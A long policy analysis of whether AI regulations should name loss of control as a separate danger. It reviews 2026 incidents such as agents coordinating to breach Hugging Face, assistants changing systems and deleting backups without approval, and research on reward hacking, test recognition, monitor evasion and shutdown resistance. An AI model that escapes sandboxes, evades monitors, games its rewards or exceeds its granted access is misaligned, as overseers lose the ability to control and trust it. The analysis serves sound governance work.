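OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable cyber capabilities soon. A government with a good cyber benchmark could identify these models whether or not they had ever misbehaved.

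A cyber rating can also lead to better control of agents. After the breach, OpenAI required monitoring of its models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. It extended the rule to all tool use for its newer Astra models, which it thought might have critical cyber capabilities. The monitoring covers misbehaviour of any kind, including an agent adopting another agent's goals. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A regulator could get some protection against loss of control, without naming it, by attaching a similar duty to its cyber threshold, though Executive Order 14409 includes no such duty.

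### What a cyber benchmark would miss

Setting the threshold would be difficult. If officials based it on Internal Model 1, whose agents found previously unknown flaws, they could miss weaker models that do damage with simple methods. Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems using only basic techniques, so a threshold low enough to catch every model that can do this might also cover many ordinary ones. A benchmark that tests agents one at a time also may not predict what many agents can do together. OpenAI found that the message board made its agents far more capable than any would have been alone.

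A more basic objection is that a benchmark measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromised infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The model's skill would be the same either way, so a test of that skill would not detect the difference. Anthropic's three models likewise differed mainly in what they did once the evidence suggested that their targets were real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three cases, but its newest model was the one that stopped, and a ranking by hacking ability could easily rate the best-behaved model as the most dangerous.

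A list that names only cyber skills could be enough, whatever a model's tendencies, if every highly skilled model were securely contained as soon as the skill appeared. That would be a sound policy, and nobody would need to predict how a model will behave. But containment would have to start during training. The first message on OpenAI's improvised board dates from May 12, while training was under way, and two weeks later the agents had found a way onto the internet. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to find out what safeguards the models needed. A review before release would have come too late even if OpenAI had planned a release, and the Medicare agent was also internal.

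Cyber testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face breach, the British incident and all three of Anthropic's July cases happened during tests of hacking skill, with some or all of the usual safeguards off. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents at outside evaluators, where a badly configured test environment let its models reach the public internet. These tests are necessary, and AISI and Anthropic have both promised tighter controls on them. But a government that names only cyber capabilities is asking for more of these tests without giving developers a reason to check whether agents will stay inside the test environment.

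Some of the agents' misbehaviour in 2026 needed little or no hacking. The British agent's most serious attempt relied on invented people and social pressure, which an ordinary cyber benchmark might not measure. In August an Australian's AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, linked the case to misaligned goals and unintended behaviour. The harm was trivial and the owner could stop using the assistant, so this was not strictly loss of control.

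But the same pattern could do serious damage where an agent has more authority. In the hospital upgrade example, the agent deleted the backups on computers it had been left in charge of. In the hypothetical company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, coding agents make so many approved changes that no one can follow their combined effect. None of these agents would need to break into anything, because people had already given them access.

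## Can loss of control be tested well enough to set a threshold?

A government that wanted its rules to cover agents like these would have to decide which test results count as a failure. This is fairly simple for hacking, because an agent either gets into a test network or it doesn't. For loss of control, nobody can yet say what passing a test would mean. This is the strongest technical objection to listing loss of control, and recent research supports much of it, though the same research finds similar gaps in testing for a danger that nearly every government lists.

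### Nineteen studies of eight properties

Uuk and colleagues published a scoping review of the evidence in October 2026. They chose studies mainly for their influence and relevance and did not try to find every one. They undertook it because the EU Code requires developers to assess loss of control, yet nobody had graded the research that such an assessment would rely on. They considered only the active kind, in which a system resists its operators because power or survival would help it reach its goals. From published accounts of how this might happen, they drew eight properties:

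- agency, the ability to plan and act independently
- autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training
- persuasion
- reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way a task measures success
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, including whether it is in a test
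- strategic deception.

The review covers 19 studies from 2024 and 2025. Some tested for several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all. Three reviewers independently scored each assessment on three kinds of validity.

Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Needham and colleagues, for instance, reported that models often recognise evaluations. But the models may have seen public test questions during training and remembered them, rather than working out that they were being tested. The reviewers scored the study's construct validity as insufficient.

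A test has content validity if it covers the whole property it is meant to measure. To spread across the internet, an agent would have to obtain computing power, avoid detection and keep its copies running. The two studies of replication tested parts of this process, but neither tested a model on a realistic version of the whole process.

Salvi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how well models persuade people, but under controlled conditions and with a fairly uniform group of participants. Its results may therefore not hold outside the experiment (a problem of external validity), and the trial doesn't show whether a model could persuade a security engineer to leave it running.

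The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided. A single "insufficient" made the assessment speculative. If at least two of the three scores were "reasonable" and none was "insufficient", the property was rated highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the study's findings. Any other combination of scores made the rating weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The reviewers then combined the assessments for each property, and called the property speculative if the evidence for and against it was about equal.

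| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Combined judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
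| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

The studies in the review were evenly split on situational awareness, but it was rated weakly implausible because the best study, by Phuong and colleagues, found evidence against it, and one of the three studies in favour was only speculative.

### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". The label grades the strength and direction of the evidence. It is not a probability and does not mean "unlikely". If ten flawed studies all found that models constantly deceived people, deception would still be rated "weakly plausible".

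The review's evidence is also old for this field. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so it covers none of the agents involved in the 2026 incidents.

Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. A few models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The reviewers still advised caution, because ordinary training may not include such a series of tasks.

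About 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", and under the scoring rule a study with mostly cautious ratings automatically receives one of the two "weakly" labels. Goal misgeneralisation therefore gets the same label as strategic deception, even though it has one study behind it and strategic deception has seven. Uuk and colleagues also examined what stricter or more generous reviewers might have concluded. With strict scoring, strategic deception would be the only property still weakly plausible. With generous scoring, strategic deception and agency would become highly plausible, and situational awareness would move from implausible to plausible.

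No study received a "reasonable" score for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that no responsible study of the most dangerous properties could. To prove that an agent can spread across the internet and survive attempts to remove it, a researcher would have to let an agent try to do this. A regulator who waited for such evidence might get it only from a disaster. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for loss of control as for risks with simpler causes.

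### Tests that models recognise

In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, Bengio and colleagues judged that reliable testing before release was becoming harder. Models could more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected.

This is hard to reconcile with a verdict of "weakly implausible" on situational awareness. Part of the difference comes from newer models, and the rest probably comes from the term itself, which covers several skills. Some tests ask whether a model can report on its own internal workings, and others ask whether it notices that a scenario is artificial. The second skill matters more to a regulator, because a model that behaves well after noticing a test may behave differently in real use. In 2026, some of Anthropic's models mistook real companies for simulated ones, so a model's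 judgement that it is or isn't in a test can't be relied on.

Testers could also count how often agents misbehave. Suppose that in the same set of scenarios one model's agents cheated in 1% of runs and another's in 50%. If other testers repeated the work and found a similar gap, that would be evidence against the idea that propensities are too vague to measure. But the rates would measure only cheating, not whether an agent resists correction or whether its operators could recover if it did. An agent that cheats may still stop when told to. A low rate could also mean that a model was good at recognising tests. Even so, cheating matters for control because it can be the first step in an escape, as it was for the agents that broke into Hugging Face while looking for test answers.

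The comparison also would not establish what rate was acceptable. If a company ran a million tasks a day and its agents cheated in 1% of them, there would be 10,000 cases a day. Most might be trivial, such as an agent editing a test so that faulty code passes, but a regulator would need a way to work out how many were not.

### How to calculate a threshold for hacking

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating misuse risk. It starts from expected harm, which is the number of attacks in a year times the chance that each succeeds times the average damage from a successful attack, and then calculates how much a model would add to that harm.

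Suppose that criminals break into large companies' networks and hold their data to ransom. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of damage each. That comes to $100 billion a year. Now suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The paper assumes that it would lead to 10% more attempts. It sets their success rate at 60%, because the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten tries. The additional harm is

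5,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

With nine other kinds of attack included, the total is $67.9 billion. Suppose a government would accept no more than $1 billion a year. (SB 53 uses the same figure, but for a single incident.) The developer would then have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what they would have if the model were open to the public. An auditor could test whether the developer's identity checks and monitoring achieved this.

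The dollar figures are shaky, as Anterola and colleagues admit. Most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses. They adjusted the ten categories to add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI gives defenders. When they estimated the success rate for this kind of attack by multiplying the chances at each stage, they got 8.4% instead of 60%.

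For this reason, their proposed minimum threshold takes effect when a model can complete the whole simulated attack even once within 100 million tokens, regardless of the dollar amount. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all ten tries, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in two. The threshold has to include a fixed token limit because models succeed more often with more computation.

### The missing inputs

Anterola and colleagues could not do the same for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that their annual number is effectively zero, nobody has measured the chance of completing one from start to finish, and the casualties are hypothetical. The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and concludes that experts would have to estimate how much AI helps at each. It proposes no working threshold without those estimates.

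Almost every government that lists dangerous capabilities includes biological weapons, even though they have no calculated threshold. If listing a danger required one, most existing lists would contain only hacking. Anyone who objects to listing loss of control because it lacks metrics therefore needs to show that a threshold for it is harder to set than one for biological weapons.

Carlucci and colleagues considered building a quantitative model of loss of control but decided against it for three reasons. No established framework breaks the path to loss of control into measurable steps. No catastrophic case has happened from which to estimate a rate. And tests of what AI models tend to do are still too immature to provide the numbers.

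| Input | Hacking | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the way to harm | Standard catalogues of attack methods | A proposed sequence of six stages | No established sequence |
| Past cases | Decades of breaches and crime reports | Almost no sophisticated attacks | No catastrophic cases |
| Chance of success | Full attacks on simulated networks | Uplift studies and expert judgement | Tests of separate properties, mostly in artificial settings |
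| Harm from each case | Damage surveys and breach costs | Hypothetical casualties | Estimates from scenarios |

Multiplying by the number of attempts also works poorly for loss of control. It makes sense when attempts succeed or fail independently, as those of separate criminal gangs usually do. But copies of a model have the same weaknesses, and if they can communicate, one may help another escape. A failure that seems rare in single runs could then happen in hundreds of runs at once.

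A threshold does not require an estimate of harm. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose acting when a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as its past trend for at least three months. They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than the company's best model from 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 points a year, so Mythos did not meet the threshold.

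This approach worked because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each already published a threshold for faster AI progress, which made it possible to look for a version compatible with all three. A regulator could try something similar for a warning sign of loss of control, such as a sudden rise in how often agents evade their monitors. But the regulator would first need a measure of evasion that both developers and outside testers trusted.

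### Telling an agent to stop

The most direct substitute is a controllability test. A tester gives an agent a task, orders it partway through to stop or change course, and records what it does. Such tests could cover all three abilities in the EU Code's definition: directing a model, modifying it and shutting it down.

If an agent obeys 300 stop orders out of 300 in such a test, a tester can be 95% confident that it would disobey less than about 1% of the time under the same conditions. To establish a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A small test can easily miss rare failures. When Anthropic reviewed its own tests, it found only six problem runs in 141,006. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six.

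Long-horizon agents are even harder to test. If each run lasts three days, 300 trials require 900 days of running time, though many can run in parallel. Shorter trials would reduce that total but would miss failures that appear only late in a run, such as an agent forgetting its instructions.

The scenario also has to leave the agent a reasonable alternative to harmful action. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 major models in crises that included a threat of shutdown, and models sometimes took harmful steps to avoid it. But as Uuk and colleagues point out, the scenarios made harmful action the only way for the model to achieve its goal. The models may have been pursuing that goal rather than trying to preserve themselves. Testing whether an agent obeys a simple stop order avoids some of this difficulty, because the tester doesn't need to know why the agent carried on. Whether it resisted the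 order or overlooked it, the operator could not rely on it to stop.

The acceptable failure rate would have to depend on the agent's work. Disobeying one order in a hundred might be tolerable in an agent that books gym classes, but not in one that runs a power station. A single threshold for a model would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. No controllability test would detect the passive kind of loss of control, in which the agents would stop if asked but people depend on them too much to ask.

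### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

Another proposal combines many tests into one score. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires a motive, an ability and weak supervision. They divide these three factors into 13 aspects, including power-seeking, cyber skills and deception, measure them with 29 tasks, and multiply the three factor scores.

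Because the three factors are multiplied, a model gets a high score only if all three are high. For example, a model with 0.4 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for evading monitors would score 0.11. If better training halved its motive score, the total would fall to 0.06 with no change in capability. The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

To test whether the score predicts failure, the researchers built 400 simulated cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful aim while hiding it from a monitor. An agent failed if it achieved the aim and the monitor did not notice. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.54 to 0.95, because there were so few models. When the researchers compared scores and failures scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to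 0.57.

The results suggest that capability isn't enough to predict this kind of failure. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Huang and colleagues also used the score to reduce failures. They retrained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on its weakest aspects of motive and told the monitor which tricks to expect, and the failure rate fell from 32% to 22%.

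The score is not yet a sound basis for a legal threshold. The researchers designed each simulated scenario around one aspect from each of the three factors, so the tests overlap heavily with the outcomes they predict. A correlation with real incidents would be far more convincing. The paper says current scores are below the level that might enable loss of control, but it doesn't derive that level. A regulator could use the score to decide which models to examine first, but couldn't yet justify banning a model for scoring 0.2.

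### Measuring the company instead

A regulator could also test the organisation that runs the agents. Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to their hypothetical AI developer. One checks a company's published rules for gaps. Using it, they found a named authority that could expand the use of a new model, but none that could restrict it. Another identifies control actions that could come too late or not at all, such as an order to shut down an agent after it has done the damage.

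The third is about how safeguards that work today could stop working through ordinary use. For instance, a company might replace a model overnight while its monitors are still set up for the old one. Reviewers might also judge an agent's code less independently because they read the agent's explanation first. Testing the model would not reveal either problem.

These methods give a regulator things to measure now:

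- the share of agent activity that the company monitors
- the time between an alert and someone acting on it
- the volume of agents' changes compared with the number that reviewers can handle
- the number and age of exceptions to the rules on what agents may access.

A legal limit on any of these would be much easier to write than one on "loss of control". If monitoring takes 30 minutes to detect a problem, for example, a regulator could forbid agents from doing anything irreversible in less time than that. Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing only summary figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

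But good figures would not prove that a model was safe. The analysis relied on public documents, and other analysts might identify different hazards. The third method also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards, so it could miss a model that had learned to evade them.

Limits on permissions, which Stix and colleagues recommend as a starting point, go further and can be set without answering most questions about the model. In the hacking calculation, Anterola and colleagues estimate that the same model would add $67.9 billion of annual harm if anyone could use it, but about $0.3 billion if only screened customers could. A government could similarly set levels of access for agents, from reading files to changing live systems to renting computers, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. But an agent may get access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents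 did in 2026, so permission limits still depend on testing whether the barriers hold.

Incident triggers need no forecast because stricter duties would begin only after a specified event, such as an agent continuing after a stop order or entering a network that was off limits. Reports of these events would also start to build the missing record of past cases. Uuk and colleagues support incident reporting but consider it insufficient for the worst scenarios, which might be impossible to detect, to trace to a particular model or to recover from. Incident triggers would work best if small failures reliably came before large ones, but nobody has established that they do.

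### Rules before metrics

In a June 2026 commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, warns against legislating on dangers before there is an accepted way to measure them. Khan notes that two of the blueprint's main dangers, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, have no accepted measurement. The blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies it would be measuring. Even the definitions could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had yet to settle which incidents companies must report.

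Khan is mostly worried about the part of the blueprint that would override state laws. Congress could override them in a day, while the tests might take years to develop. In the meantime, California's SB 53 would no longer apply and the federal system that replaced it would not yet work. This is a good argument against overriding state laws early, but a weaker one against naming loss of control, because a federal law could name the danger, pay for the tests and leave state laws in force until the tests were ready.

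Supporters of listing reply that naming a risk prompts people to build tests for it, and there is some evidence for this. Uuk and colleagues did their review because the EU Code lists loss of control. Biology offers a closer parallel, since CBRN risks were listed first and a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is now working on ways to model them for the EU AI Act.

The reply is easy to overstate, however, because researchers were clearly willing to study these properties without being required to. Most of the 19 studies in the review came out before the EU published the final Code in July 2025, and Britain's AI Security Institute built its replication tests without any legal list. A legal duty seems more likely to help with the next stage, which is comparing the tests, agreeing on standard versions and running them on every new model. Academics get little credit for that work,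 and companies have little reason to pay for it unless a regulator will use the results.

A legal duty could also make the tests less reliable. A company that needs a particular score to access a market has a reason to train its models for that score, and a model that can recognise the test may learn to behave well only during it. Regulators would have to keep changing the scenarios and check the results against how agents behaved in real use.

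If governments required testing before they set a pass mark, early mistakes would do less damage. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill takes this approach. Developers would have to take part in its testing programme, but a bad result would not by itself stop a release.

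## Should a government list name loss of control separately?

A government can guard against runaway agents without naming loss of control in its rules. It can test models for hacking skill, as the United States does, or give developers a general duty to prevent harm, as British MPs have suggested. Supporters of listing loss of control separately argue mainly that the harm could be permanent and that no existing agency is responsible for it. Opponents worry about the shortage of experts, vague wording and the motives of the companies that raise the alarm. The case for a separate listing is stronger if it only requires developers to look for the danger and report it than if it lets officials stop a model.

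### Harm that nobody can undo

Most regulators learn from failure. After a plane crash, for example, investigators find the faulty part and airlines replace it. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach may not work for loss of control, which may be irreversible. They add that risk-based regulation assumes somebody can foresee the harm, and that ethics guidelines depend on voluntary compliance.

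Some failures would probably be permanent, for technical reasons. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and that ordinary training already produces many copies of a model. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that a developer has deleted every copy. A dangerous model that could rent computers and copy itself would be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme countermeasures, including disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail.

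Opponents can reply that other dangers are irreversible too, since an engineered virus would also be hard to recall. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a notice for a report launch, describes extreme AI risks in general as "irreversible". Irreversibility also concerns how bad a harm would be, not how likely it is, and none of the agents in the known incidents of 2026 seems to have stayed beyond its developer's reach. But biological weapons have their own entry on almost every list, so a government that considers loss of control similarly irreversible has a reason to name it too.

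### The option to restrain AI later

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly concerned with a different kind of irreversibility: governments might decide that AI development has become too dangerous and find that they can no longer restrain it. The paper describes a possible regime in which countries ban training runs above a compute threshold, move AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. Of 15 developments that could undermine this regime, it rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and continued progress in training algorithms.

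Better algorithms can remove a policy option while governments wait. According to estimates that Barnett cites, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would miss the new model.

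This argument supports tracking chips more than adding to a list of dangers, because a country could name loss of control in every statute and still let chips spread until nobody could find them. But Barnett also wants developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, with particular attention to AI that automates AI research, and a government can't ask for such reports without naming what it wants to know.

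Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that weak benchmarks make it hard to set red lines for capabilities. He therefore recommends acting early, and considers the downsides relatively small. A sceptic could object that this reasoning would justify acting early at any time, whatever the evidence. The objection is serious for restrictions on research, which could be very expensive, but weaker for a reporting duty, because a legislature can repeal it if the reports contain nothing worrying.

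### A danger with no agency of its own

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services coding agent received a routine bug-fixing task. It chose deleting and rebuilding a live system as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the agent was working as designed. There was no weapon or intruder, so the agencies that deal with weapons and hacking had little reason to get involved.

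Supporters of a separate entry think nobody will be responsible for such cases until a law assigns them. A named risk can also attract money and staff, since a personnel office can recruit much more easily for a danger that appears in its instructions. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects responses to Executive Order 14409 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In it, O'Brien described biosecurity threats and loss of control as near-future risks, and recommended that the government hire a wider range of AI security specialists and keep a reserve of experts who already have security clearances.

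The best argument against a separate entry is that agents will do their damage in places that already have regulators. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction" of existing risks rather than simply adding a new category. On this view, a banking regulator should deal with an agent that gets out of control in a bank, because its staff understand how payment systems fail. A separate entry might encourage that regulator to leave the problem to an AI office whose staff lack that expertise.

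This works for banks and hospitals, but it works badly for an agent inside an AI company before release, because no sector regulator oversees it. The attack on Hugging Face began in that setting. A separate entry would therefore be most useful where a developer is testing or using its own models.

### Microsoft's call for legal limits

On December 8, 2026, Microsoft asked for much stronger rules. Its president, Smith (2026), wrote in the post *AI safety can't wait* that AI systems had "defied instructions" during the year. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the longer report published with the post, refers to "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months". This uses the phrase more loosely than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose definition those incidents do not meet.

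Microsoft wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. Under its plan, the government would have to test the most advanced models before release, and could halt a release until the developer made the model safer. Brad Smith also wants to put two activities off limits to private companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*:

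- building AI applications whose purpose is to break encryption
- letting AI build ever more capable AI by itself, with unlimited computing power and no meaningful human oversight.

Smith compares these limits to those on the nuclear industry, where private companies can generate electricity but can't possess the fuel for nuclear submarines (Sataua, 2026, *Microsoft's president compares AI's most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power*).

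Neither limit uses the words "loss of control". Microsoft uses the phrase to explain its worry, but the limits themselves cover activities that an inspector could look for. The second limit would still be hard to apply. No company has unlimited computing power, so the limit would never apply if read literally, and "meaningful" oversight could mean anything from approving each experiment to holding a monthly meeting. The Microsoft report has a more workable version, with limits that tighten as a system's autonomy and capability increase. It is also more tentative than Smith, calling for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

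The plan would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, from government testing to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, so the exemption would become risky if open models became dangerous.

Smith argues for a law because even safety-minded labs "keep rushing forward", each expecting its competitors to do the same. Critics can reply that countries behave the same way. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, quotes a passage in which Smith accepts this and describes a system that nobody inside it controls. An American limit on self-improving AI would not bind a laboratory in China. Microsoft proposes that governments cooperate on testing, customer checks and incident response, which would help them learn what others were doing but wouldn't by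 itself stop anyone.

### Scarce experts and demonstrated threats

People who defend a focus on hacking and weapons mostly argue that these risks should come first. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warns, in the joint commentary with Ferren, that too broad a definition of "covered frontier model" would use up "the limited talent available to do this work". Nguyen also thinks that AI companies "tend to see existential risk in every corner" and lack the national security experience to judge which risks officials can act on.

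Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has likewise emphasised dangerous people. In May 2026 he told CNBC that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded Britain's AI institute, discussed why cyberattacks are "today's leading AI risks" with Smith, in *Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith*, a podcast. (Sunak advises both Microsoft and Anthropic.)

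None of this justifies leaving loss of control out permanently. Nguyen also warns against a definition so narrow that dangerous capabilities escape evaluation, and includes "autonomous operations" among the areas the government should consider. Matthew Ferren says the order is meant to give defenders time to fix software before attackers get comparable tools, but he wants a more comprehensive approach to follow. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls the cyber focus "understandable" but asks the government to count CBRN capabilities and the automation of AI research as well.

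The talent argument is strongest for tests that need separate specialists. A study of whether a model conceals its abilities, for example, may take months of work by people who could otherwise test for bioweapons uplift. But some checks add little work. A team that already runs hundreds of hacking trials could tell the agent to stop partway through some of them and check whether it does.

The argument for addressing demonstrated threats first also excludes agents less clearly than it used to. On June 23, 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a real loss-of-control incident. Within about a month, the Hugging Face breach had shown that agents can escape supervision for days. It did not show that they can make recovery impossible, and an official who wants to spend scarce money on proven harms can still put ransomware first.

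### Who decides what a vague entry means

A law that names a danger without defining it can give officials too much power. If a law let a minister suspend any model that posed a "loss-of-control risk", the minister could use that power against a coding agent that had ignored one instruction, or against a company that had criticised the government. Microsoft's Brad Smith complained in July 2026 that the United States already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses can't plan without rules, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026).

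Vague wording can also leave the decision to companies. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control "through adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms" until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the deployed model. The last part closely follows the EU Code, but Microsoft adds conditions about mechanism and deployment. An agent that forgets its instructions on the third day of a task and carries on after an order to stop would probably meet the Code's definition, but it might not meet Microsoft's, because forgetting isn't obviously adaptive, deceptive or self-reinforcing. It is also debatable whether a model in an internal test counts as "deployed".

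Legislators could answer both complaints by defining the term. A shorter list would not necessarily leave officials with less discretion. Executive Order 14409 names only hacking, yet the threshold is secret and officials decide which models cross it. A definition also needs to be more precise when it triggers stronger powers. Police can question someone on much weaker evidence than they need for an arrest, and a regulator could similarly ask for an incident report under a broad definition but need a narrow one to halt a release. Microsoft proposes a similar order, in which officials would first ask for more information and testing, and restrict access to computing power only where necessary.

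### The motives of AI companies

A company that warns that its model might escape is also telling customers how capable the model is. If the warning leads to expensive rules, large companies can afford them more easily than new competitors can. People suspected commercial motives in warnings about AI before the current agents existed. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) observed that some groups in the debate over AI risk were "motivated by potential business revenue" and others by national security. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but that it should not become a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

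Microsoft's proposals show how hard it is to infer a motive. The company would lose business if governments capped the computing power that private labs could use. But it is one of the largest cloud providers, so it could meet a duty to verify customers' identities more easily than a small rival could. It has, however, offered to help smaller providers comply.

A company's motives justify checking its evidence, but not ignoring it. Much of the evidence about the 2026 incidents did not come from marketing departments. Hugging Face, for example, announced the attack on its own systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported its own agents' misbehaviour. Nobody has proposed removing cyberattacks from the lists on these grounds, even though a company can also advertise a model by saying it is too good at finding vulnerabilities to release.

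### Resilience instead of longer lists

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation built on the idea that society needs many defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand harm and recover, the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a rule that governs only a few leading developers gives temporary protection, because other people will soon have similar models.

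Resilience has the advantage that nobody has to predict the cause of the harm. A hospital with backups on a disconnected machine can recover from an agent that deletes its files, whether a criminal directed the agent, its operator gave it a bad instruction, or it failed to follow its instructions. The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) notes that most existing frameworks focus on AI suppliers, which supports the complaint that governments have neglected everyone else.

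Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with the industry about how quickly AI will change society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate its own development, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. They think the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. Two of them had developed the same theme in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet and objects to treating it as "akin to a separate species".

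Resilience is probably the better tool for passive loss of control. A bank with enough trained staff to run its lending by hand can switch off its agents, and testing the model would not give it that ability. For active loss of control, the usefulness of resilience depends on how far the loss of control has progressed. Disconnected backups can restore deleted files but can't remove an agent that has spread to other computers, and nothing helps after human extinction.

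The two approaches compete mainly for money and attention. Microsoft's report calls for both mandatory testing and social resilience. A public incident report about an escaped agent could also help a hospital decide what to prepare for. Still, Kapoor and colleagues give legislators a good reason not to spend years perfecting a list while hospitals have no working backups.

### Naming the behaviours

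A government could also leave out the term "loss of control" and name specific actions it doesn't want agents to take, such as continuing after an order to stop, copying themselves to another computer without permission, using access that nobody granted, or disabling their monitors. An investigator could often establish from logs that an agent had done these things, without deciding what it wanted. Nobody would have to agree that agents can "go rogue". *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) rejects that description but accepts that AI poses risks.

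Bollinger and colleagues give this approach some empirical support. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber operations and human-rights investigations, and identified 12 traces that a misbehaving agent might leave. The specialists had most confidence in two signs in an agent's work: doing far more than the task requires, and using methods as sophisticated as a state intelligence service's for a trivial goal. They trusted unusual timing much less, because other software can easily produce the same pattern. These signs are useful for deciding which agents to investigate, but it would be difficult to write a law that prohibits an agent from doing more than its task requires.

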